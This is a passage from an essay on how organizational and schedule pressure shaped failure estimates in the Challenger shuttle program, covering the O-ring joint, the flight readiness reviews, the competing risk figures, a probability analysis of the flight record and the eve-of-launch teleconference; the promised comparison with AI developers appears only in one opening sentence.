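# Organizational pressure on failure estimates in the Challenger shuttle program and at AI developers

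## The booster joint, the safety reviews and the accident

The American space shuttle Challenger was lost with all seven people aboard on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after liftoff. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle. The accident has become a standard case in the study of how organizations judge risk, partly because estimates made before it differed so widely. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. The companies that train the most capable AI models now make a similar judgment when they decide, while competing for customers, which catastrophic failures are likely enough to guard against.

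A shuttle on the launch pad had three main parts. The orbiter, a winged craft about the size of an airliner, carried the crew. It rode on a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. A solid rocket booster on each side of the tank burned for about two minutes and then fell into the sea, where NASA recovered it for reuse. The shuttle first flew in April 1981. It had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last, according to the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which conducted the official inquiry.

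NASA had never launched astronauts on solid-fuel boosters before the shuttle. It chose them mainly because they looked cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones. In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked the Utah company Thiokol (later Morton Thiokol) last of four bidders on design and development. Thiokol still won the contract because it offered the lowest cost per flight and the selection officials judged its technical weaknesses easy to correct.

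### The joint

Thiokol built each booster in segments because it had to travel by rail from Utah to Florida. The segments were steel cylinders about 12 feet across, filled with fuel, and workers at the launch site stacked four of them to make a booster. At each joint they made there, called a field joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid down into a slot on the rim of the lower one (the clevis), and 177 steel pins around the circumference held the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in channels in the inner wall of the slot and pressed against the tang. Only insulation separated the rings from the burning fuel, with putty filling the gap in the insulation where two segments met.

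The O-rings needed gas pressure to seal properly. Thiokol's engineers expected ignition pressure to push on the putty, the putty to compress the air in front of it, and that air to push the first ring (the primary) into the gap between the tang and clevis. If the primary failed, the gas would push the secondary ring into place in the same way.

Thiokol adapted the joint from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. On the Titan, the insulation of one segment fitted tightly against the insulation of the next, so the single O-ring was rarely exposed to the full pressure. On the shuttle, the O-rings bore most of the pressure. Thiokol added the second ring to improve the joint, but making room for it required a longer tang, which bends more easily.

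The engineers expected pressure to press the tang and the inner wall of the clevis together and squeeze the rings tighter. In September 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the two surfaces moved apart instead. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the official history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, explains that the joint was thicker and stiffer than the case walls above and below it. Under pressure the thinner walls bulged outward and pried the tang and clevis apart. Engineers called this joint rotation.

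The rings therefore had to seal before the gap grew too wide. The Commission calculated that in the joint that failed on Challenger, the gap at the primary ring could widen by 0.029 inches, about a tenth of the ring's thickness, and finished widening 0.6 seconds after ignition. Ideally the gas would seat the ring within the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The secondary ring was at a further disadvantage because gas didn't press on it until the primary had leaked, and by then the gap might be too wide for it to seal. In August 1985 the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told Marshall that the secondary would seal during the first 0.17 seconds, that it was less likely to seal after that, and that it had only a slight chance beyond 0.33 seconds.

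People disagreed from the start about how serious this was. Thiokol's engineers pointed out that the rings in the 1977 test had leaked only in the last of 20 cycles of pressure and release, and that no real motor would go through that many. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wanted a redesign. In January 1979 he wrote a memo, signed by his superior John Miller, that called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol. According to *The Challenger Accident*, their main reason was that whole motors kept firing successfully on the test stand. Those firings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because technicians had crawled inside the test motors after assembly and packed extra putty into the voids, which nobody could do on a motor bound for launch.

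### Erosion, blow-by and the criticality labels

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight and on many later ones. Engineers distinguished erosion, in which gas burns away part of a ring, from blow-by, in which gas or soot gets past the ring. In its milder form, erosion happens to a ring that has already sealed, when a thin jet of gas comes through a hole in the putty and eats into one spot. Blow-by is more alarming because the ring has not yet sealed, and the gas streaming around it removes rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, described blow-by to the Commission as a race between the ring's sealing and its burning away.

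The putty made both problems harder to manage. Workers checked that the rings were in place by pumping gas into the space between them, and from early 1984 they tested the field joints at a pressure high enough to blow holes in the putty. Hot gas could jet through each hole. Putty without holes was also dangerous because it could delay the pressure from reaching the primary ring. In one trial at 75°F, it held the pressure back for 0.53 seconds, by which time the gap was almost fully open. At 20°F the delay was 1.9 seconds.

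NASA ranked every part of the shuttle by what would happen if it failed. The Commission gives the list:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew; no backup |
| Criticality 1R | The same, but only if the part and its backup both fail |
| Criticality 2 and 2R | Failure could end the mission, without or with a backup |
| Criticality 3 | Everything else |

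In November 1980 the field joint went on the list as 1R, with the R standing for redundancy, but the entry also stated that nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work above about 40 percent of the motor's maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall changed the label to Criticality 1 in December 1982 and described the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

The program required most systems to survive a single failure. A Criticality 1 part did not meet this rule, so it needed a waiver, or signed permission to fly anyway. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later told the Commission that people in the program considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

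Several managers testified that they had never taken the new label to mean that the backup was gone. NASA's analysts always assumed the worst conditions when they assigned a label, and Glynn Lunney, then the manager of the whole shuttle program, understood the change to mean only that the backup might fail when the parts fit badly. The Commission objected that neither the list entry nor the waiver contained this qualification. That is a little harsh, since the entry did say that the secondary ring might lose its grip "in some cases". Still, the managers treated a formal warning as a technicality. Much of the paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall continued to list the joint as 1R, and one tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

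### The chain of reviews

Before each launch, every organization involved had to certify that its part was ready. They did this in the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractors and ended at NASA headquarters about two weeks before the flight. The booster reviews took place in the following order.

| Level | Organization | Role | Official in January 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
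| IV | Morton Thiokol, Utah | Built the boosters and certified them in writing | Joseph Kilminster, vice president for booster programs |
| III | Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama | Managed the boosters, the main engines and the external tank | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager |
| II | Johnson Space Center, Houston | Ran the shuttle program and managed the orbiter | Arnold Aldrich, program manager |
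| I | NASA headquarters, Washington | Held the final review | Jesse Moore, associate administrator for space flight |

Marshall added two reviews of its own between Levels III and II, one by its shuttle projects office and one by the center's director. A third center, Kennedy in Florida, assembled and launched the shuttles.

The review chain had a sensible enough design, in which each level reported to the one above and asked hard questions of the one below. But each level had more hardware to cover than the one below it and less time for each part. In February 1985, Marshall's projects office received an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage that included cold weather among its concerns. By the time the analysis reached Level I, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

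A second safeguard failed in a similar way. In July 1985, after gas had burned past the primary O-ring in another booster joint and into the secondary one, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve or explain the problem before flying again. He then waived the constraint himself six times in a row before Challenger's last mission. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem and that the review records would show it. The Commission reviewed the records and found that neither Moore nor Aldrich had known of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. The several inches of paperwork certifying Challenger for its final flight did not mention the O-rings.

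### The accident

The launch on 28 January 1986 was the coldest of the program, with the air at 36°F, 15 degrees below the previous record. The joint that failed was about 28°F at its coldest point. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching in such cold, but the company's managers reversed that advice during a teleconference with Marshall.

An O-ring at 75°F recovers its shape five times as fast as one at 30°F, so on that morning the rings probably could not follow the metal as the gap opened. The tight fit of the parts also made sealing harder. Earlier flights had slightly stretched the reused steel segments, and the gap in the failed joint initially averaged only about 0.004 inches. This squashed the ring against all the walls of its channel and left no space for gas to get behind it and push. When investigators reproduced this fit on a small test rig, the rings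 failed to seal at 25°F and did not seal reliably without blow-by until 55°F.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. Cameras recorded a puff of smoke from the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. More puffs followed at about three per second, roughly the rate at which the boosters vibrated at liftoff, and then the smoke stopped. The Commission could not establish whether the leak continued unseen or debris from the burning fuel plugged it until steering and high-altitude winds shook the plug loose. At about 58 seconds a flame appeared at the same spot and burned toward the external tank and the struts that held the booster's lower end. The booster swung loose, the tank ruptured, and at about 73 seconds the vehicle began to break up. The forces of flight tore the orbiter apart, but the crew cabin stayed intact until it hit the Atlantic.

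The accident killed Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, the satellite engineer Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was going to give lessons from orbit.

The Commission blamed the failure on a joint design "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", including temperature, the dimensions of the parts, their reuse and the behavior of the putty. Other joints on the same two boosters had been about as cold and as tight that morning, and investigators never learned whether gas had damaged those as well. The probability of failure therefore rose as several conditions combined, with no clear temperature at which the joint would fail. An organization needs a sound estimate for this kind of hazard.

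### The Rogers Commission

President Ronald Reagan ordered an inquiry on 3 February 1986. The order asked for the probable cause of the accident and for recommendations within 120 days (Reagan Library, 1986). The inquiry is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. Neil Armstrong was vice chairman, and the other members included the astronaut Sally Ride, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna and Richard Feynman, a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had won the Nobel Prize in 1965. Feynman became its best-known member. NASA habitually took each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe, which he compared to "a kind of Russian roulette". The two famous estimates come from a separate appendix he wrote on the shuttle's reliability.

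The Commission held public hearings and collected memos, test reports and review charts going back to the 1970s, and most later accounts of the accident rely on that record. Because the Commission decided against a detailed investigation of the whole shuttle program, the record covers the booster joint in depth but has much less evidence on the other ways a shuttle could be lost.

The Commission believed the joint was so plainly dangerous that the people running the booster program at Marshall and Thiokol should have recognized the danger, if they had not already, and that they failed to warn their superiors. *The Challenger Accident* calls this an oversimplification. It argues that Marshall's people had studied the joint carefully, sincerely concluded that it was safe, and reported this to their superiors. As Marshall's official history, it is not a neutral source, and the Criticality 1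 entry of 1982 is some evidence against its account. The two accounts agree on the physics and most of the documents, but disagree about what the managers believed.

On either account, the gap between the estimates needs explaining. Managers and engineers in the same program were judging the same vehicle with the same record of 24 flights, yet their failure estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

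## Where 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 came from, and how they compare with the flight record

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix, made both figures famous. Feynman noted that if management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman interviewed engineers and managers, read a NASA safety study and did some arithmetic of his own. The estimates he gathered concern different events. Several are for a single rocket, others are for the shuttle's main engines, and only a few are for the whole vehicle. His inquiry was much less systematic than in the usual retelling, where two groups answer the same question.

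| Estimate | Who gave it | What fails | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 100 | "Working engineers", unnamed | Whole shuttle, with loss of life | None stated |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | Whole shuttle, with loss of life | "Engineering judgment" |
| 1 in 25 | Louis Ullian, range safety officer | One solid-fuel rocket of any kind | Count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| 1 in 50 | Feynman, adjusting Ullian's count | One solid-fuel rocket of a mature design | Allowance for the early failures of new designs |
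| Below 1 in 100 at best, but probably not 1 in 1,000 | Feynman, adjusting Ullian's count | One solid-fuel rocket built with special care | Judgment |
| At least 1 in 500 | Feynman | Mission, through unforeseen engine trouble | Failures per second of engine running time |
| 1 in 10,000 | Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | Mission, through the main engines | None stated |
| 1 in 300 | Engineers at Marshall | Mission, through the main engines | None stated |
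| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | Mission, through the main engines | None stated |
| 1 or 2 in 100 | An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | Mission, through the main engines | None stated |
| On the order of 1 in 100 | Feynman's conclusion | Whole shuttle | Overall judgment |

Ullian's count is the only estimate here that rests on a large number of flights, but it needs two adjustments before it applies to the shuttle. First, some of the 121 failures happened on the first few flights of new rockets, when designers were still finding their mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He thought great care might get the figure below 1 in 100. Second, a shuttle flies on two boosters, which doubles the rate. A pair of ordinary mature rockets would fail about once in 25 flights, and a pair of very good ones about once in 50. Feynman's booster figures therefore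 give a higher risk than 1 in 100, even without the engines, the tank or the orbiter. He did not reconcile these figures with 1 in 100, and said only that the risk was around a percent and that it was difficult to be more accurate.

The 1 in 100 figure is also hard to trace to particular engineers, because Feynman attributes it to them as a group. He reports separate numbers for only two groups of engineers, both of which worked on the main engines, and their estimates differed by a factor of 33. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to that of NASA's management than to that of the engineers at Marshall. Rocketdyne sold the engines, but it is unclear whether that influenced its engineers' estimate.

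### The engine figures

Feynman explained his own engine estimate in enough detail to check it. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first 125,000 seconds and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is about 500 missions for one engine, and the chance of a surprise is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

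A shuttle has three main engines, so if every unforeseen engine failure destroyed the vehicle, the risk per flight would be three times the risk per engine, or about 1 in 170. Feynman expected some failures to stay inside one engine, and the shuttle could abort its mission on the other two. He in effect treated these two factors as canceling the tripling, and concluded that unforeseen failures alone ruled out an estimate below 1 in 500 per flight. Known problems that the engineers had not yet solved added to that risk.

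Feynman's guess of one surprise was lenient. Three serious failures in the latest 125,000 seconds is a rate of about 1 in 83 per engine per mission, and he assumed a sixth of that. His estimate allowed for a great deal of further improvement by the engineers, and it was still 200 times management's figure.

Feynman's 1988 memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, describes how he got some of the other numbers. At Marshall he met three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, and asked each to write down the probability that an engine failure would keep a flight from being completed. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control in manufacturing and engineering judgment. When Feynman pressed him for a number, Lovingood said 100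 percent, minus a small amount. Feynman asked how small, and he said 1 in 100,000.

This is the closest anyone came to asking both sides the same question. It involved four people, one of them a manager, and concerned the engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. It is nearly worthless as a survey, but the four worked together on the same machine, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap of more than 300 to 1 between their estimates.

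### The plutonium study

Lovingood later sent Feynman the document his number came from, "Space Shuttle Data for Planetary Mission RTG Safety Analysis", which NASA's Johnson Space Center had issued on 15 February 1985. An RTG, or radioisotope thermoelectric generator, makes electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft powered by RTGs from the shuttle, including the Jupiter probe Galileo, and an accident during launch could have scattered the plutonium. The White House had to approve such launches and wanted to know how likely an accident was.

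The study argued that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The passage then contrasted unmanned programs, which used numerical probabilities, with manned ones, which used engineering judgment.

By then NASA had already received worse failure figures. Jones, of NASA's Ames center, describes them in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, drawing on a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The first study for the plutonium launches identified the boosters as the greatest danger and found that solid-fuel rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA instead "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

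The contractor was the J. H. Wiggins Company, and the assumed figures went into the literature under its name. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists Wiggins's 1982 estimate for the loss of a shuttle crew as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, "based on engineering judgment". That entry does not show that the contractor had collected failure data pointing to a far higher risk.

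The Air Force reviewed the study, complained of "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100. In 1983 Robert Weatherwax of Sierra Energy and Risk Assessment, who worked on the problem with the physicist William Colglazier, redid the Wiggins analysis, giving more weight to the historical data. Benjamin and colleagues give his result as about 1 in 35.

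NASA's own estimate, by contrast, fell. In the 1985 study, according to Jones, Johnson assigned the boosters a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, at most a tenth of the figure NASA had assumed three years before. The study dates from the same month that Marshall's projects office received the 18-page analysis of damaged O-rings.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain how such a figure got into calculations that looked independent. NASA required its analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data, and those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. The early studies still put the chance of losing the whole shuttle at about one in several thousand, so even calculations that used NASA's booster estimate did not support the low figure for the complete vehicle. Paté-Cornell and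 Dillon add that people at NASA often casually quoted probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, sometimes for a subsystem and sometimes for an entire mission, which may be how a figure for the boosters came to be applied to the whole shuttle.

The dispute over the boosters was still open when Challenger flew. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, which advised the White House on launches with radioactive cargo, had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Its members, who came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, told two House subcommittees in March 1986 that they had raised the difference with NASA several times. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, the Pentagon's member said "we couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as 1 in 100,000. The data covered 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets.

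NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, replied that the calculations ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins of a rocket built to carry people. This is a fair objection to a raw count, and Feynman made a similar allowance when he moved from 1 in 25 to 1 in 50. But even getting from the 1-in-40 record to the panel's 1 in 1,000 requires assuming that the shuttle's boosters were 25 times less likely to fail than their predecessors, and getting to 1 in 100,000 requires assuming they were 2,500 times less likely.

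Silveira also called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective" and said NASA had built the boosters to that level. This partly answers Feynman's question about the word "necessarily". The number started as a target, and NASA then reported it as a property of the hardware.

The gap between the estimates shrinks a little in fair comparisons but remains. For the engines, estimates by engineers and managers at Marshall differed by a factor of about 300. For the boosters, NASA's figure was about 1,000 times lower than the Air Force's and nearly 3,000 times lower than Weatherwax's.

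### What 25 flights could show

Suppose every flight carries the same independent risk *p*. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴, and the probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is *p*(1 − *p*)²⁴. The results for several values of *p* are below.

| Risk per flight | Probability of 24 safe flights | Probability of 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.08 | 0.0080 |
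| 1 in 25 | 0.38 | 0.0150 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.00098 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 |

By the morning of 28 January 1986, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was nearly certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, and likely even if it was 1 in 100. Because it was less than 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, anyone who took it as strong evidence of safety was making a mistake in arithmetic. By the usual 95 percent standard, 24 successes rule out only risks worse than about 1 in 8.5. To establish 1 in 100,000 by the same standard, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years.

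A single loss is strong evidence for the engineers' estimate over management's because it would be far more surprising if management were right. The whole sequence, 24 safe flights and then the loss of Challenger, is nearly 800 times more probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. Someone who had considered management's figure a thousand times more likely to be correct than the engineers' would have considered the two close to equally likely after the accident.

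The 1 in 100,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the flight record even when applied only to the boosters, which are what the 1985 study rated. If that rating had been right, the chance of a booster destroying a shuttle at some point in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, yet a booster failure destroyed Challenger.

An estimate of the risk per flight has to cover both the shuttle and the decision to launch it, because astronauts are exposed to both. Challenger launched in colder weather than any shuttle before it, and a booster launched on a warm day was certainly safer, so a defender of the low figure might argue that the accident reflected a bad decision rather than the machine's reliability. But NASA did not attach a minimum temperature to its 1 in 100,000, so the accident still counts against that figure.

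One loss is much less useful for choosing among the higher estimates. In the table, the sequence has nearly the same probability at 1 in 10 as at 1 in 100, and it is only about twice as probable at the best-fitting value, 1 in 25. The Challenger loss was strong evidence against management's estimate, but it did not confirm the engineers' 1 in 100. It was also mild evidence against the nuclear panel's compromise of 1 in 1,000, because the sequence is about eight times less probable at that rate than at 1 in 100.

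The comparison so far counts each flight only as a success or a failure, which ignores much of what NASA knew. Feynman argued that a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce only a long string of perfect flights, while a risk large enough to matter would cause troubles and near failures early on. The shuttle had many of these, including the burned O-rings. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work by the risk analyst Stan Kaplan, who used Bayes's rule (the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence) to show that the near misses before Challenger could already have indicated a much higher risk than NASA estimated.

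### The full record

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or one in about 68 flights. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after foam from the external tank had punctured a wing during launch. With so few losses, the record is compatible with an average risk from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 per flight. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times more probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000.

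The flight record supports the engineers less well on the main engines, the one component about which Feynman polled them. No shuttle was ever lost to its main engines. If the engine estimates are read as risks of losing the vehicle, 135 flights without such a loss had a probability of about 64 percent at the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300 and nearly 100 percent at management's 1 in 100,000, which slightly favors management. At the consultant's upper figure of 2 in 100, the probability was only 7 percent. This is a loose test, because NASA improved the engines after 1986 and the engineers had been asked about uncompleted flights, which are more common than destroyed vehicles. Still, the flights vindicated the engineers' view of the shuttle as a whole, but did little to confirm or refute their view of the engines.

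### Risk assessments after 1986

After the accident, NASA slowly began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates a system's failure probability from the probabilities of the chains of events that lead to failure. At first it did so because approval of the Galileo launch required it. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report the Galileo result and the 1995 range, and the other figures come from Benjamin and colleagues.

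| Assessment | Probability of losing a shuttle | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| For the Galileo launch, late 1980s | 1 in 78 (median) | Ascent only |
| 1995 | 1 in 131, with a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Ascent and landing, some components left out |
| 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, but without integrating the parts |
| 2003 to 2010, several versions | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full mission |

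None of these estimates is close to 1 in 100,000. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the estimated risk fell by a factor of three, partly because NASA had made the shuttle safer and partly, it seems, because the analysts left things out. It rose again after Columbia was lost. Before Discovery made the first flight after that accident, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 100. *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) described this as more than twice the estimate NASA had issued before Columbia.

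Near the end of the program, NASA's analysts took their latest risk model of the shuttle, which included everything they had learned from the two accidents, and applied it to the design as it stood at various earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk of the first launch, in April 1981, at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a *Florida Today* report with slightly different numbers: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. By both accounts, the early shuttle was roughly ten times as dangerous as the engineers' figure implied.

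*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the model's estimate of risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger, and that it fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. Benjamin and colleagues put the drop after the post-Challenger redesign at about 40 percent. But in the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 percent.

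Some of the danger was in the shuttle's flight software, even though Feynman judged its checking to be of the highest quality and saw no sign there of the slackening standards he found elsewhere. According to Orr's (2015) retrospective review of errors in that software, the chance that a software fault would kill the crew during the first ascent was 1 in 600, which is close to Feynman's minimum estimate for the engines.

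At the risks *Florida Today* reported, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and the chance of flying 24 without a loss was about 7 percent. Either NASA was lucky or the model is somewhat too pessimistic about the early years, and the flight record can't show which. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding plot the retrospective curve as the "actual" risk and conclude that the assessments of the 1990s were many times too favorable. But that curve also comes from a model. After Challenger, NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one, which is compatible with the estimates they criticize.

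Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate the risk that a competent assessment would have found just before Challenger's last flight, without what was later learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the true risk was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have come out near 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times management's figure of 1 in 100,000.

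In 1983, more than two years before the accident, Weatherwax calculated a risk of 1 in 35 from the record of earlier rockets. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, told *Florida Today* that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is probably true of the 1 in 10 figure but not of Weatherwax's.

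## The view that schedule pressure overrode the engineers

NASA had promised many more shuttle flights than it could deliver. The best-known explanation of the gap between the estimates is that managers at NASA and Thiokol discounted their engineers' warnings because heeding them would have meant flying less. This explanation rests largely on the findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident and the testimony of two Thiokol engineers, Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster motor project and was at Kennedy for the launch.

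The planned schedule made sense only if the shuttle was very safe. In 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. At that rate, the engineers' figure of a 1 in 100 risk per flight means a 21 percent chance of losing a shuttle in any given year. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA would lose one about every 4,000 years. A manager who accepted the engineers' figure would have had to admit that NASA was likely to lose all four of its shuttles in under 20 years, though this doesn't show that anyone picked the lower figure to suit the schedule.

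### A flight rate NASA could not reach

The pressure began with the budget. NASA's first shuttle design was fully reusable and would have cost an estimated $10 billion to $13 billion to develop, a price that Congress and the White House budget office disliked. According to the Commission, NASA settled in 1972 on a design that it expected to develop for $6.2 billion but that would cost more to operate. NASA still advertised the shuttle as cheap, routine access to space.

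The only easy way to lower the cost per flight was to fly more often. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put the program's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the extra cost of each flight at around $60 million. At eight flights a year, each flight therefore cost about $210 million, and at 24 it cost about $110 million. The total annual cost would still have risen from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion, so the Committee considered cost per flight a misleading target. NASA had still committed itself to lower prices for its customers.

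The Committee compared NASA's forecasts with the flights it achieved in two fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Forecast in 1976 | Planned in August 1983 | Flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in July 1982, after four test flights. On the day the fourth landed, President Reagan made the shuttle the country's main launcher for both civil and military missions. The Commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the program, yet NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986. Two of these, carrying Galileo and another spacecraft to Jupiter, had to launch in May or early June or wait a year for the planets to line up again.

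The strain was visible in the months before the accident. In October 1985 NASA cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that the orbiter program needed for spare parts and other logistics. Technicians took 45 parts from other orbiters to get Challenger ready. Some contract workers at Kennedy worked 72 or more hours a week. On 6 January 1986, operators who had been on duty for 11 hours accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the external tank of the shuttle that flew before Challenger, minutes before its scheduled launch. The countdown stopped with 31 seconds to go. If the shuttle had launched, it might not have reached orbit, according to the House Committee.

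The schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's final readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found O-ring erosion in one of that mission's field joints only after that review.

After the accident, rumors spread that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The Commission questioned under oath everyone who had a significant part in the launch decision and found no evidence of outside intervention. In this account, the pressure therefore came from commitments NASA had already made, which needed no outside enforcement.

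### Thiokol's stake

From July 1983, NASA paid Thiokol its costs plus a fee that grew as those costs fell. The House Committee estimated that at the time of the accident the company stood to earn a fee of about $75 million. The fee is weaker evidence of a motive to launch than it looks, because NASA could also penalize Thiokol if a booster caused an accident. NASA could penalize late deliveries too, but a postponed launch did not count as one.

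Thiokol had more reason to worry about its relationship with NASA. In July 1985 Boisjoly reported that NASA was so concerned about the joint that it had asked Thiokol's competitors how they designed theirs. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". That motive is an inference, because in the testimony the Commission quoted about the company's private discussion, the managers talked about O-rings and Marshall's reaction but did not mention the contract.

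### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Shortly after noon on 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and aimed for the next morning. It asked everyone involved to report any obstacle, and nobody mentioned the boosters. About two hours later in Utah, Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling heard how cold the night would be and called the O-ring engineers together. He then phoned McDonald, who obtained a forecast of 22°F before dawn and 26°F at launch time. McDonald told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature. McDonald wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision.

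Thiokol and Marshall first spoke at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, and the two senior Marshall managers on the line understood the call differently. Lovingood, who later gave Feynman the failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the engines, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich, the program manager in Houston, and to bring Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. He mentioned the concern to Lucas but did not invite him to join the next call, and he told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

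The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. No one had thought to invite a safety representative. Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rings and thicken their grease, so the primary ring would seat later. If the primary ring then failed, it might be too late for the secondary ring to take over. His main evidence was the launch of January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F and the blow-by was the worst yet. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't and knew only that the conditions were moving "away from goodness". Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight.

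Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, turned to Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, who said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then challenged their reasoning, arguing that the program had officially been flying since 1982 with a joint that depended on one seal, and that nothing in Thiokol's charts showed that this seal would fail. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

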